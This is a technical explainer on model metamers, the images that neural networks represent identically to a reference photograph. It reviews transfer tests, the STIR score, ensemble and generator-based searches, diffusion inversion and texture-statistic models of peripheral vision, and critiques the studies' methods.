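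Adversarial training also improved transfer between hearing networks, whether the changes were made to the sound wave (p = 0.011) or the cochleagram (p < 0.001). However, metamers of the standard hearing network transferred better than those of the standard visual one. Feather and colleagues suggest this is because all the hearing networks start from the same fixed cochleagram, so they share any invariances it introduces.

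These results closely resemble the ones for people. Feather and colleagues compared the observer networks' average accuracy with human accuracy on the same metamers, for 219 stages of visual networks and 144 stages of hearing networks. They found a correlation of at least 0.86 for each sense.

Some of that correlation reflects depth. Nearly all people and networks recognise metamers from early stages, but few recognise those from late stages, so the two scores would be correlated across stages even if they were unrelated among late stages. But the scores also moved together when the networks changed. Adversarial training raised both, and reducing aliasing raised both at the intermediate stages but had little effect on either at the end of the network.

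### Invariances that belong to one network

Networks usually don't recognise the metamers of other networks trained for the same task. If a network had only the invariances that its task requires, the others would share them and would recognise its metamers. Feather and colleagues therefore conclude that each network also has idiosyncratic invariances, which neither people nor other networks share.

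Suppose three numbers describe an image: s for shape, t for texture and u for colour. In photographs all three are equal, positive for birds and negative for boats. People tell birds from boats by shape alone. Network A computes s + t, network B computes s + u, and each classifies the image as a bird if its sum is positive.

| Image (s, t, u) | What people call it | Network A, s + t | Network B, s + u |
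|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1), the photograph | Bird | 2 | 2 |
| (−1, 3, −1), a metamer for A | Boat | 2 | −2 |
| (−1, −1, 3), a metamer for B | Boat | −2 | 2 |
| (−1, 3, 3), a metamer for both | Boat | 2 | 2 |

Both networks classify every photograph correctly, so training would not favour either one. Feather and colleagues make the same point about real networks, which have so many adjustable weights that training settles on one of many functions that fit the data. These functions agree on photographs but can differ on other images.

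Metamers might also fail to transfer because the observer network often misclassifies unusual images. For example, it may misclassify a noisy picture of a bear that any person would recognise. This is unlikely to be the main cause, because people could not recognise most of the late-stage metamers either.

Feather and colleagues infer from the transfer test that adversarial training removes some of a network's idiosyncratic invariances. If it had only replaced them with different ones, other networks would have recognised the new metamers no better than the old ones, but they did recognise them better. Robust networks recognising one another's metamers could account for only part of this improvement. Only five of the visual networks were adversarially trained, so even perfect agreement among them could raise the average by only about 14 percentage points.

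A transfer test can miss differences between networks and people. In the last row of the table, both networks classify (−1, 3, 3) as a bird, but people call it a boat. If every network shared an invariance that people lack, the resulting metamers would transfer perfectly, but people would still fail to recognise them.

### Scoring what two networks share

A category label is a coarse measure, since a network can give two images the same label while representing them quite differently. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, compare the activations instead. Their score, called STIR (Similarity Through Inverted Representations), takes four steps:

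1. Choose a set of photographs, X.
2. Make a metamer of each one for the first network, m₁, to give a second set, X′.
3. Pass both sets through the second network, m₂.
4. Measure how similar its activations for X′ are to its activations for X.

The last step uses centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 that is high when pairs of images with similar activations in one set also have similar activations in the other. Researchers usually apply CKA to two networks' activations for the same photographs. That comparison would not reveal the difference between the toy networks, which both output 2s for every photograph and would score 1.

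Nanda and colleagues tested pairs of ResNet18 networks that differed in their random starting weights, their training or both. They used 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories, and recorded the activations just before the final layer. The last column of the table below shows how often the two networks gave the metamers the same label.

| Source of the metamers | Observer | STIR | CKA on photographs | Same label |
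|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 0.56–0.61 | 0.97 | 35–52% |
| Adversarially trained | Adversarially trained | 0.93–0.94 | 0.94 | 89–90% |
| Adversarially trained | Standard | 0.51 | 0.54 | 56% |
| Standard | Adversarially trained | 0.41 | 0.54 | 14% |

Two standard networks look almost identical when compared on photographs, but they share far fewer of their invariances than two adversarially trained networks do. Standard networks also share fewer of their invariances in deeper layers, as in the transfer test.

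The score depends on which network the metamers were generated for. An adversarially trained network gave a standard network's metamers the same label as the standard network only 14 per cent of the time. When the metamers were instead generated for the adversarially trained network, the two networks agreed 56 per cent of the time. A high score does not mean that a network is good at its task, because a network that gave the same output for every image would share all the invariances of any other network.

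These numbers only partly support the claim that adversarial training makes metamers easier for other networks to recognise. Standard networks agreed with the source network's label somewhat more often when the metamers came from an adversarially trained network (56 per cent, against 35–52 per cent), but STIR was slightly lower (0.51, against 0.56–0.61). The large improvement came when both networks were adversarially trained in the same way. Nanda and colleagues also compared three methods of training for robustness. The resulting networks had similar accuracy and robustness, but most pairs scored only about 0.5, so some of what two robust networks share must come from using the same training method.

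These scores describe the metamers that a search from random noise finds. Nanda and colleagues also ran a search that matched the first network's activations while pushing the second network's activations as far from the original as possible. STIR then fell to 0.10 or less for every pair, including the pair of adversarially trained networks. So even networks that share most of their invariances on average have some metamers that do not transfer.

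*What Happens During Finetuning of Vision Transformers* (2023) uses STIR to study fine-tuning, in which engineers train an existing network further on a new task. The score's direction separates the invariances a network loses from those it gains. The fine-tuned network has lost an invariance if it responds differently to a reference image and the original network's metamer of that image. It has gained one if the original network responds differently to a reference image and the fine-tuned network's metamer of it. Ordinary CKA gives a single number for both changes.

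Networks that process graphs can help show whether the pattern is specific to images and sounds. A graph is a set of nodes joined by links, and each node has a list of features. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* kept the links fixed and searched for new features that matched the first layer's activations. In one typical case, the network kept the same label for 96 per cent of the nodes, although the new features had a similarity of only 0.11 to the originals, on a scale where 1 means the same pattern. Searching for new links instead produced no metamers. The structure stayed almost the same, yet about a fifth of the labels changed. These networks also have large invariances, then, but only to some kinds of change. The paper's test across networks cannot show whether the invariances are idiosyncratic, because it retrained each network on the others' metamers and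 then tested it on the original data. Accuracy stayed between 71 and 78 per cent, compared with 76 to 78 per cent after ordinary training. The drop that the paper calls "dramatic" for one network was less than six percentage points.

### Screening metamers before an experiment

Other networks' accuracy predicts human accuracy well, so Feather and colleagues suggest using networks to screen for metamers that people will not recognise. A person can see only one version of each photograph and tires after a few hundred trials, but an observer network can classify every metamer from every stage in minutes. Researchers could use the results to choose the networks and stages whose metamers they show to people.

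Screening saves little money, because participants in the image experiments earned about $7 each, or roughly $140 for a group of 20. Making the metamers takes far longer than classifying them, so it would save the most time to make a small batch first, say 40 images, and continue only if the observers' answers look promising.

The correlation is based on averages over many images, so it does not show that networks can predict which individual metamers people will recognise. A new network and all the observer networks might also share an invariance that people lack, as in the last row of the toy table. Low transfer is a good reason to expect that people will not recognise a network's metamers, but if transfer is high, a human experiment is still needed to confirm that people recognise them.

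### Matching several networks at once

If idiosyncratic invariances make metamers unrecognisable, an image that matches the reference in several networks at once should be easier to recognise, since an invariance of only one network cannot shape it. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* tests this idea. For networks f₁, f₂ and so on, the search tries to make every term of this sum small:

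Σₖ ‖fₖ(x′) − fₖ(x)‖ / ‖fₖ(x)‖.

Each term is the mismatch that Feather and colleagues minimise for a single network. The program cycles through the networks, taking ten steps to reduce each one's mismatch before moving to the next. It starts from faint noise on mid-grey and runs for 40,000 steps.

The paper made metamers at 20, 50 and 80 per cent of each network's depth, using photographs from the same 16 categories as the human experiments. It describes the metamers from the deepest of these stages as follows:

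| Set | Networks | Late-stage metamers |
|---|---|---|
| One convolutional network | VGG-19 | Unrecognisable |
| One transformer | ViT-B | Unrecognisable |
| Convolutional ensemble | AlexNet, ResNet18, ResNet50, ConvNeXt-B | Recognisable, with some noise |
| Robust convolutional ensemble | Robust AlexNet, ResNet18 and ConvNeXt-B | Recognisable and clear, with a checkerboard pattern |
| Transformer ensemble | DeiT-S, ViT-B, Swin-B, XCiT-S | Neither natural-looking nor recognisable |
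| Robust transformer ensemble | Robust versions of the same four | Natural-looking, but other networks rarely recognise them |

About 25 networks that were not used to make the metamers served as observers. Their average accuracy was 48 per cent for early-stage metamers, 55 per cent for middle-stage ones and 42 per cent for late-stage ones. The paper reports that late-stage accuracy was below 20 per cent in most earlier experiments. In another test, with 100 random combinations of two to ten networks, middle-stage accuracy averaged 75 per cent, and including adversarially trained networks tended to raise it.

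If the matches were good, these results support Feather and colleagues' explanation. Combining convolutional networks would not have helped if they all had the same unhelpful invariances. The transformer ensemble may have failed because transformers share invariances that other networks lack, or because the search did not work well on transformers.

### Testing the claim about ensembles

No experiment tested whether people could recognise the ensemble metamers. The paper's claim that they are recognisable is based on results from other networks, how the examples look and nine measures of image quality. One measure estimates noise by adding up the differences between neighbouring pixels, several compare the metamer with its reference, and another uses CLIP to rate the image on scales such as natural or artificial.

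None of these measures can replace a recognition test with people. A metamer that turned a red car blue would score worse on several comparisons with the reference, although people would still call it a car. The observer networks also have weaknesses, since they recognised early-stage metamers less often than middle-stage ones even though early stages keep more of the photograph. The paper notes that small changes can make a network misclassify an image that people identify easily. Human answers would be most informative for metamers from the robust transformers, which look natural but confuse other networks.

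The quality of the matches is also unclear. The paper compares distributions of distances between activations, but it does not give the final matching error for each image or the error for unrelated photographs. Matching four networks imposes many more conditions than matching one, so the search may settle on a compromise that matches none of them closely. Such an image would not be a metamer of any of the networks, but it might still look like the reference for the same reason that images made with a smoothness penalty do.

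The comparison between single networks and ensembles also does not isolate the effect of combining networks. The single convolutional network, VGG-19, is not in the convolutional ensemble, so some of the difference could come from the choice of networks. A fairer test would be to make metamers from AlexNet, ResNet18, ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-B separately, using the same search, and compare them with metamers from the ensemble. It would also include stages beyond 80 per cent of the networks' depth, since human recognition in the 2023 experiments was lowest at the last stages.

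Even a perfect ensemble metamer would be weak evidence in favour of the individual networks. It is a metamer for every network in the ensemble, so if people could not recognise it, every network would fail the recognition test. But each network might still have countless other metamers that people could not recognise, even if they could recognise this one. The reference photograph is also in every network's metamer set, so finding one recognisable image there proves nothing about the network.

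In the toy example, suppose a search starts from noise in which s, t and u are independent, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the search matches only network A, people call about 8 per cent of the resulting images a boat. If it matches both networks, the figure falls to about 1 per cent, because the search leaves less of the starting noise in place. Matching both networks makes the metamers more recognisable, but network A still computes s + t and represents (−1, 3, −1) exactly as it represents the bird.

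## Searching through an image generator instead of pixels

*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* obtained more natural metamers by matching several networks at once. Another way is to use an image generator, a trained network that turns a short list of numbers, called a code, into an image resembling natural ones. The search adjusts the code instead of the pixels, so every image it tries will look at least somewhat natural.

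In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (ICLR 2026), Lorenzo Tausani and colleagues use a generator to search for the largest changes to an image that a network tolerates, a method they call Stretch-and-Squeeze. Some of its results look like the opposite of those from the pixel search, but the generator is not the only difference between the two searches.

### Three meanings of "pixel space"

"Pixel space" can mean the numbers a search adjusts, the stage it matches, or the space in which it measures an image's distance from the reference.

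| Choice | Pixel search | Stretch-and-Squeeze |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers the search adjusts | 150,528 pixel values | 4,096 numbers in the generator's code |
| What it tries to keep the same | Every activation at one stage | The activation of one unit |
| Where it increases the difference from the reference | Nowhere | Pixels, a middle layer or a late layer |

A search that adjusts pixels normally matches a later stage of the network, since matching the pixels would only copy the photograph. Stretch-and-Squeeze can make an image's pixels differ more from the reference without adjusting any pixel directly.

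### How Stretch-and-Squeeze works

The main experiments target units in the output layer of ResNet50, which has one unit for each ImageNet category, such as "cup". The reference is either a photograph or a "most exciting image", which an earlier evolutionary search optimized to activate the unit as strongly as possible.

Write a(x) for the unit's activation and r(x) for the pixels or activations where the difference counts. The search looks for an image x′ that makes

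|a(x′) − a(x)| small and ‖r(x′) − r(x)‖ large.

The small quantity is the "squeeze" and the large one is the "stretch". Each iteration has four steps:

1. The algorithm draws 50 codes at random from a probability distribution.
2. The generator turns them into images, and the network processes the images.
3. The algorithm ranks the images on both goals.
4. It shifts the distribution towards the codes of the best 15 images and adjusts its spread.

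After at most 500 iterations, the search has tried up to 25,000 images.

Ranking is awkward because the two goals have different units. Suppose five candidates have the following scores:

| Candidate | Distance from the reference | Error in the unit's activation | Pareto front |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 1 | First |
| B | 280 | 3 | First |
| C | 180 | 2 | Second |
| D | 260 | 4 | Second |
| E | 170 | 5 | Third |

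One could multiply the error by a weight and subtract it from the distance, but the ranking would then depend on an arbitrary weight. B scores higher than A with a weight of 10 (250 to 190), but lower with a weight of 100 (−20 to 100).

Pareto ranking needs no weight. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on both goals and better on at least one. Nothing dominates A or B, so they form the first front. A dominates C and B dominates D. Once A and B are set aside, nothing dominates C or D, so they form the second front. Within a front, Tausani and colleagues put the image with the smallest activation error first, because they found it hard to reach the right activation while also increasing the distance. The full order is A, B, C, D, E.

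The algorithm needs only the responses to each image, not their derivatives, so in principle it could work on cells in a living brain, where nobody can calculate how a pixel affects a response. Researchers can record only a small fraction of the cells in a brain area, so Tausani and colleagues simulated this limit by measuring distance with only 1,000 or 100 randomly chosen units of a layer. The resulting images resembled those from the full layer. The team has not yet tried the method on a real brain.

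A short code makes this kind of search practical. The evolutionary algorithm's running time grows with the square of the number of values it adjusts. An image has about 37 times as many values as the code, so the algorithm would run roughly 1,350 times slower if it adjusted pixels instead. With the code, 500 iterations took about two minutes on one workstation. A pixel search takes longer, but it has to match a whole stage of the network instead of a single number.

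### What each choice of space changed

Tausani and colleagues ran the search ten times for each of 77 output units, in both a standard and an adversarially trained ResNet50. The kind of change depended on where they measured distance:

| Where the search increased the difference | Main changes in the images |
|---|---|
| Pixels | Luminance and contrast, sometimes size |
| Middle layer | Texture and colour |
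| Late layer | Pose or viewpoint, sometimes several copies of the object |

These descriptions come from looking at the images. As a more objective check, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell from an image's pixels which of the three spaces the search had used. It was right nearly always for the standard network and more than 80 per cent of the time for the robust one, compared with a third for guessing. So the three groups differ, but this doesn't confirm that "texture" or "pose" is the best name for the difference.

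The search objective partly determines these results. For the robust network, the average distance in pixels was 271, which is a change of 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1 if spread evenly over all 150,528 values. A pixel can move by more than 0.5 only if it crosses from the dark half of the scale to the bright half, or the other way. A search that rewards distance in pixels therefore favours images with much of the brightness reversed, and it shows how much of this reversal the network's unit tolerates.

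In the same experiment, the unit's activation fell by 34 per cent on average, so the unit was not strictly invariant to the changes. But the starting point was a most exciting image, so the activation could still be high after the drop. For example, if such an image gave an activation of 40 and the most effective photograph gave 25, a drop of 34 per cent would leave 26.4, which is still higher than for any photograph. Most of the images the method found produced activations within the top 0.1 per cent of those for natural images. The most extreme rotations, shifts and changes of size that the researchers tried changed the pixels less but reduced the activation much more.

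### The test with 25 people

For the recognition test, Tausani and colleagues used 120 photographs as references, ten from each of 12 ImageNet categories, including goldfish, cup and grand piano. For each photograph, they made six images, one for each of the three spaces in each of the two versions of ResNet50.

They recruited 25 people through the website Prolific. Each person classified 540 images, including original photographs and most exciting images. Each image appeared for 50 milliseconds, followed by a 20-millisecond blank and 200 milliseconds of noise. The person then chose one of the 12 categories, so guessing would be right 8.3 per cent of the time. The exposure was a sixth as long as in the experiments of Feather and colleagues, so the scores from the two studies are not directly comparable.

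People recognised images from the robust network more often than those from the standard network (p < 0.0001). For the robust network, recognition was best when the search had increased the distance in pixels, worse for the middle layer and worst for the late layer. For the standard network, images from the late layer were the easiest to recognise. In the supplement's table of statistics, the comparison between the standard network's late and middle layers has the opposite sign, but the other comparisons support the text. The late layer clearly did better than pixels, and pixels and the middle layer did not detectably differ (p = 0.32).

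The comparison between the two networks is the most convincing part of this experiment. Both searches used the same generator and photographs, and when they increased the distance in pixels, both reached an average of about 281. Yet people recognised the robust network's images more often, so neither the generator nor the pixel distance can explain the difference. This result, from a very different search, supports the conclusion from pixel-search metamers that adversarial training makes a network's invariances more human-like.

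The effect of depth is harder to interpret. A search could stop early once 90 per cent of its images activated the unit at least as strongly as the most effective of about 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. When the references were most exciting images, 87 per cent of the standard network's pixel searches never met this criterion, compared with 6 per cent of its late-layer searches. The pixel searches that fell short averaged 77 per cent of the activation produced by the most effective photograph. If the same happened with the 120 photographs, the standard network's pixel images may have been harder to recognise partly because they activated the unit less.

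The decline with depth in the robust network may also depend on its training, which limited the total length of each adversarial change. Tausani and colleagues repeated the test on a network whose training instead limited the change to each pixel value separately, using other networks rather than people as observers. Observers trained in the same way recognised images from the deeper layers at least as well as those from pixels.

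### Comparing the images with metamers

Tausani and colleagues also made metamers of the same 120 photographs with the published code from the 2023 study. Six network architectures, each in a standard and a robust version, classified both kinds of image. These are the average accuracies of the standard observers:

| Source network | Space | Pixel-search metamers | Stretch-and-Squeeze images |
|---|---|---|---|
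| Standard ResNet50 | Pixels | 0.999 | 0.397 |
| Standard ResNet50 | Middle layer | 0.939 | 0.476 |
| Standard ResNet50 | Late layer | 0.310 | 0.779 |
| Robust ResNet50 | Pixels | 0.998 | 0.843 |
| Robust ResNet50 | Middle layer | 0.997 | 0.722 |
| Robust ResNet50 | Late layer | 0.994 | 0.721 |

The robust observers showed a similar contrast at the late layer. They scored 0.121 on the standard network's metamers and 0.636 on its Stretch-and-Squeeze images. For the robust network, they scored 0.990 on metamers and 0.888 on Stretch-and-Squeeze images.

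The two methods seem to disagree about the standard network's late layer because the "Space" column means opposite things for the two kinds of image. It shows what the search tried to keep the same for a metamer, but what it tried to change as much as possible for a Stretch-and-Squeeze image. In the pixel rows, for example, the metamers are almost exact copies of the photographs, with an average difference of about half a brightness level per pixel value, so other networks recognise them. The Stretch-and-Squeeze images in those rows are about as different from the photographs as the search could make them.

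The two methods also differ in how many activations they match. The search for a metamer matches thousands, whereas Stretch-and-Squeeze holds one output unit near its target and leaves the other 999 free. Suppose a photograph of a cup gives 10 for "cup" and 2 for "grand piano". An image that gives 10 for "cup" and 15 for "grand piano" would satisfy the squeeze perfectly, but the network would label it a grand piano. Images from Stretch-and-Squeeze are therefore not model metamers of the output layer, let alone of the late layer.

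The searches also differ in how closely they match their targets. A pixel search only tries to reduce the mismatch, whereas Pareto ranking accepts some error in the activation to gain distance. The 34 per cent drop doesn't apply directly to this comparison, because it is relative to most exciting images. Tausani and colleagues report that the images kept about the same activation when the references were photographs.

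Finally, the pixel search can produce any image, while the generator search can produce only images its generator can make. Because the searches differ in so many ways, we can't tell which differences raised the observers' accuracy from 0.310 to 0.779. The two scores don't contradict each other, because a standard network may represent many noisy images almost exactly as it represents a cup, while most of the natural-looking images that strongly activate its "cup" unit still look like cups.

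### A distance that should be near zero

The comparison has another problem. The supplement lists the average distance between each metamer and its photograph, and the average distance between two photographs of the same class. If the search worked, the first distance should be close to zero at the matched stage.

| Network | Layer | Metamer and its photograph | Two photographs of the same class | Ratio |
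|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Middle | 978.2 | 1,478 | 66% |
| Standard | Late | 356.8 | 384.8 | 93% |
| Robust | Middle | 6.2 | 201.3 | 3% |
| Robust | Late | 8.3 | 239.1 | 3% |

At the standard network's late layer, a metamer was almost as far from its photograph as another photograph of the same class would be. If this was the layer being matched, the match failed. Many pairs of photographs would be closer, so such images would almost certainly fail the test against a million random pairs that Feather and colleagues used. Tausani and colleagues write that metamers are far closer to their photographs than natural images are to each other, which is true for the robust network but not for this layer of the standard one. They do not report applying Feather and colleagues' test or any other criterion for accepting a metamer.

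The distance might instead have been measured at a different point in the network from the one the search matched. The supplement lists 25,088 activations for the late layer, Layer4_conv7, or 512 filters at each of 7 × 7 positions. *FeatInv* (Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2025) reports that ResNet50's final block outputs 2,048 values at each of 7 × 7 positions, or 100,352 in total. Layer4_conv7 is therefore a convolution inside a block, before its branch rejoins the shortcut. Feather and colleagues match ResNet50's activations only where the branches have rejoined. If the new metamers were also matched there, their activations would match at the end of the block but could differ at Layer4_conv7.

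This would explain the large distances without a failed search, but it is only a guess. Tausani and colleagues say the metamers were made at the same three depths as their own images, which suggests that they matched the convolution inside the block. But they also say they used the original code and settings, which would suggest that they matched the end of a block. Calculating the normalised error at the stage the search matched would settle this.

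Until then, the standard network's late-layer score of 0.310 is hard to interpret. It is consistent with the earlier finding that other networks rarely recognise late-stage metamers from a standard ResNet50. But images from a failed search could also be hard to recognise, so the score doesn't show that the activations matched.

The distances also provide little support for the paper's claim that metamers explore a much narrower neighbourhood of the photograph. A metamer is by definition close to its photograph at the matched stage, but it can be far from it in pixels. For example, a photograph whose pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25 around mid-grey is about 97 from a plain grey image, while two photographs of the same class are about 143 apart. A late-stage metamer that resembles grey noise is therefore far from its photograph in pixels. The supplement gives no pixel distances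 for late-stage metamers, so it cannot show how much of the metamer set the pixel search covers.

### What a generator adds and hides

A generator acts as an image prior, which biases the search toward some images regardless of how the network represents them. The smoothness penalty used in earlier feature inversion is a weak prior that penalizes unnatural images. A generator is a much stronger prior because it cannot produce most unnatural images.

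Each of the earlier toy images is a triple (s, t, u), where s stands for shape, t for texture and u for colour. In photographs all three are equal, and people call an image a bird if s is positive and a boat if s is negative. Network A computes s + t, so the photograph (1, 1, 1) gives 2. The loose generator below lets texture differ from shape by an amount e between −0.5 and 0.5.

| What the search can produce | Images for which network A gives 2 | What people call them |
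|---|---|---|
| Any image | (s, 2 − s, u), for any s and u | Birds or boats |
| Loose generator: (c, c + e, c) | c from 0.75 to 1.25 | Birds |
| Strict generator: (c, c, c) | Only (1, 1, 1) | A bird |

Network A represents (−1, 3, −1), which people call a boat, exactly as it represents the bird. Neither generator can produce the boat, so searching through either one makes A seem to have only human-like invariances.

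A generator can also add information the network discarded. Suppose another network keeps only s. Its metamers of the bird are all the images (1, t, u), with any texture and colour. The strict generator always returns (1, 1, 1), with the right feathers and colour. Someone who saw only that image might think the network had preserved those details.

Tausani and colleagues found signs of such hiding in their own images. The images that most excite units in a standard network usually contain fine, repetitive patterns, but the Stretch-and-Squeeze images did not. They suggest that the generator strongly pushed the search towards natural images. They had avoided diffusion models and other large generators, which have an even stronger bias towards natural images, because those might add realistic detail that units in the early and middle layers don't encode.

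The length of the code is also a limitation. Matching the output of ResNet50's final block means satisfying 100,352 conditions. A search over 150,528 pixel values still has at least 50,176 independent directions left unconstrained around almost any image, but a code has only 4,096 numbers to adjust, so in general no code will satisfy all the conditions exactly. The generator is better suited to matching one unit, or the 2,048 averages near the end of the network, than an entire late stage.

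If a generator's image closely matches the target activations but people can't recognise it, the network has an invariance that people lack, even among fairly natural images. That would be stronger evidence of a practical problem than a patch of noise would be. If people do recognise the image, the reason may be the generator's prior rather than the network's representation.

### Searches that use diffusion models

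Diffusion models generate an image by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. They make far more realistic images than the generator in Stretch-and-Squeeze, and several recent methods use them to show what a network's activations contain.

*FeatInv* comes closest to a metamer search because it uses the whole final map of activations. Neukirch and colleagues took a diffusion model that already produced realistic images, kept its weights fixed, and added a second network that reads the activations and steers each step of the generation. They trained this second network on ImageNet for two to two and a half days. Generating 10,000 images then took about 12 hours, or roughly four seconds each. The method doesn't run a search for each image. The second network is trained to remove noise accurately, not to match the activations, so the researchers have to check afterwards whether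 they match.

One measure was cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of activations point in the same direction. Another was how often a network gave the generated image the same most probable label as the original.

| Network whose activations guided the image | Cosine similarity | Same label |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.40 | 63% |
| ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network | 0.61 | 76% |
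| SwinV2, a vision transformer | 0.57 | 81% |

The images look natural, but the matches are too loose for metamers. When two lists have a cosine similarity of c, the normalised error is at least √(1 − c²), whatever their magnitudes. A similarity of 0.40 therefore means an error of at least about 0.92, or a signal-to-noise ratio below 1 decibel. A network would also almost always give a successful metamer the same label as the original image, but ResNet50 changed its label for more than a third of the images.

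Other networks recognised the ResNet50 images as well as ResNet50 did. ConvNeXt kept its original label for 60 per cent of them and SwinV2 for 65 per cent. By contrast, a standard network recognises pixel-search metamers from its own late stages almost perfectly, while other networks recognise them poorly. The simplest explanation is that the diffusion model produces objects that many networks can classify, even when it misses the exact activations. Good transfer here is not evidence that ResNet50 shares its invariances with the other networks.

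*Unlocking Visual Secrets* (2024) shows more directly how a prior can supply content. It uses a diffusion model to reconstruct images from the activations of ResNet and vision transformer networks. Giving the diffusion model text as well clearly improved the images. The text did not change the activations, so the improvement came from outside them. This outside information helps to reconstruct a photograph, but it makes the image a worse guide to what the network retained.

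*Making Sense of CNNs* (2020) uses an autoencoder to compress an image into a code from which the image can be rebuilt. A reversible network then learns to divide that code into the part fixed by the tested network's activations and the part they leave open. Holding the first part constant and drawing new values for the second gives a range of images for one set of activations, without a new search each time. The differences among these images suggest what the tested network ignores. The method is limited to images the autoencoder can produce, and each result's activations still need to be checked.

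Other methods have different goals. *Structured Visual Landscape* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion model to raise or lower the activation of a network unit or a brain region. This shows which image changes affect the activation rather than which ones leave it unchanged. *Generating metamers of human scene understanding* uses diffusion to make scenes, and people judge whether each one is the same as the scene they saw. *MRD* (Beilharz and Wallis, 2025) replaces the learned generator with a renderer, a program that computes an image from a description of a three-dimensional scene, so physics restricts the possible images rather than a collection of photographs doing so.

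### Choosing a search

Searching through pixels is better than searching through a generator for finding out whether a network has any invariance that people lack, because it can reach images that no generator would make. But it is little help in predicting how the network will behave on ordinary images.

Stretch-and-Squeeze is better for finding large, fairly natural changes that leave a particular unit strongly active. A researcher could use it to see whether a "cup" unit stays active under unusual lighting or from an odd viewpoint. It is also the only one of the two that could work on a system whose derivatives are unavailable, such as a brain. To compare networks with it, researchers should use the same generator for every network and report both the final activation error and the distance from the reference. Diffusion methods like *FeatInv* are useful for picturing what a photograph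 with roughly a given set of activations might look like.

A fair comparison between pixels and generators would change one thing at a time. Researchers could use gradients to optimise pixels for Stretch-and-Squeeze's two goals, with the same "cup" unit and the same photographs. If people recognised far fewer of the resulting images, the generator would explain much of why its images are recognisable. Researchers could also use both methods to match the 2,048 averages near the end of ResNet50, accept only images below a fixed normalised error, and show those to people. None of the studies here has run either experiment.

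## Testing whether people can tell the images apart

A metamer can look different from its photograph and still pass a recognition test, as long as people name the object correctly. Researchers who study texture and peripheral vision have long used a stricter test. They build a model of some part of human vision, generate an image that produces the same model responses as a photograph, and ask people whether they can see any difference between the two.

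If people can tell a metamer from the original image, they must be using information that the model discards. If they can't, the model may keep the same information as people do, or it may keep more. A model that copied every pixel would pass both this test and the recognition test, so researchers look for the model that discards the most information while its metamers still look the same as the original.

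### Matching a texture's statistics

Two photographs of the same gravel path differ at nearly every pixel, but at a glance they show the same texture. Vision scientists describe a texture with summary statistics, which are averages over the whole image, because the values at particular positions hardly matter.

The four-pixel rows (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 0) both have an average brightness of ½. If each row is treated as a loop, the average product of neighbouring pixels is ¼ for the first and 0 for the second, so this statistic distinguishes wide stripes from narrow ones. Shifting either row along the loop changes neither statistic.

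In 1962 the vision scientist Béla Julesz suggested that people cannot tell two textures apart at a glance if enough of their pixel statistics match. He and his colleagues later proposed that statistics of pairs of pixels were enough, then disproved this by constructing textures that looked clearly different even though their statistics matched for pairs, and even triples, of pixels. *A Parametric Texture Model Based on Joint Statistics of Complex Wavelet Coefficients* (Portilla and Simoncelli, 2000) kept the general idea but replaced the pixels with the outputs of filters. These filters respond to edges and stripes of various sizes and orientations. Most of the model's statistics measure how the outputs of two filters close in position, orientation or size vary together.

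To generate a new sample of a texture, the program starts from white noise with the same mean and variance as the original. It adjusts the noise to match each of the original's statistics in turn, changing the image as little as possible, and repeats the cycle because correcting one statistic can disturb another. The process isn't guaranteed to match the statistics exactly, but it came close for the many hundreds of textures tested.

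A single synthetic image that looks wrong shows that the list of statistics is almost certainly incomplete, while one that looks right is only evidence for the list. When Portilla and Simoncelli tested their own list by removing one group of statistics at a time, at least one texture in their library came out wrong each time. They judged the results by eye rather than in an experiment with observers.

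If people rely on summary statistics, enlarging a patch should have two opposite effects. Averages over a larger area are more reliable, so it should become easier to tell gravel from grass. But it should become harder to tell two samples of gravel apart, because their averages approach the same values. *Opposing effects of selectivity and invariance in peripheral vision* reports both effects in human observers. The second is surprising because a larger patch contains more physical differences for people to find.

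### Gram matrices

Methods that take texture statistics from a deep network often use a Gram matrix. The outputs of one convolutional filter at all positions form a channel. For each pair of channels, the Gram matrix records the average product of their activations over all positions:

G(i, j) = (1/N) Σₖ F(i, k) F(j, k).

Here F(i, k) is the activation of channel i at position k, and N is the number of positions. Some researchers leave out the division by N, which only changes the scale. When i and j are the same, the entry measures how strongly that channel responds overall. The other entries measure how much two channels respond at the same positions.

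Suppose channel 1 responds to horizontal lines and channel 2 to vertical lines, at four positions.

| Image | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | G(1,1) | G(1,2) | G(2,2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses at positions 1 and 3 | (2, 0, 2, 0) | (2, 0, 2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Crosses at positions 1 and 2 | (2, 2, 0, 0) | (2, 2, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| One stronger cross | (√8, 0, 0, 0) | (√8, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
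| Lines that never cross | (2, 0, 2, 0) | (0, 2, 0, 2) | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The Gram matrix records which features occur together but not where, so if the image in the top row is the reference, a search that matched its Gram matrix could return any of the three images with crosses. A search that matched every activation could not move the crosses or merge them. Both searches would reject the lines that never cross, because G(1,2) falls to 0.

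ResNet50's first layer has 64 channels, so its Gram matrix has 2,080 distinct entries, compared with 802,816 activations. Whether people notice the lost information depends on the picture. They would immediately notice if the eyes and mouth in a portrait swapped places, but probably not if two pebbles in a bed of gravel did.

### Away from the point of gaze

Averages over a whole photograph would mix the sky with the street. Models of peripheral vision instead calculate statistics in many overlapping regions, which grow with distance from the point of gaze. Cells in the visual system have a similar arrangement, in that those serving the edge of vision respond to larger areas. The model's scaling is

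s = width of a region / distance of its centre from the point of gaze,

with both measured in degrees of visual angle. If s is 0.5, a region 10 degrees from the point of gaze is 5 degrees wide. If s is 0.1, it is 1 degree wide. A larger s discards more detail, so researchers look for the critical scaling, the largest s at which people still cannot see a difference.

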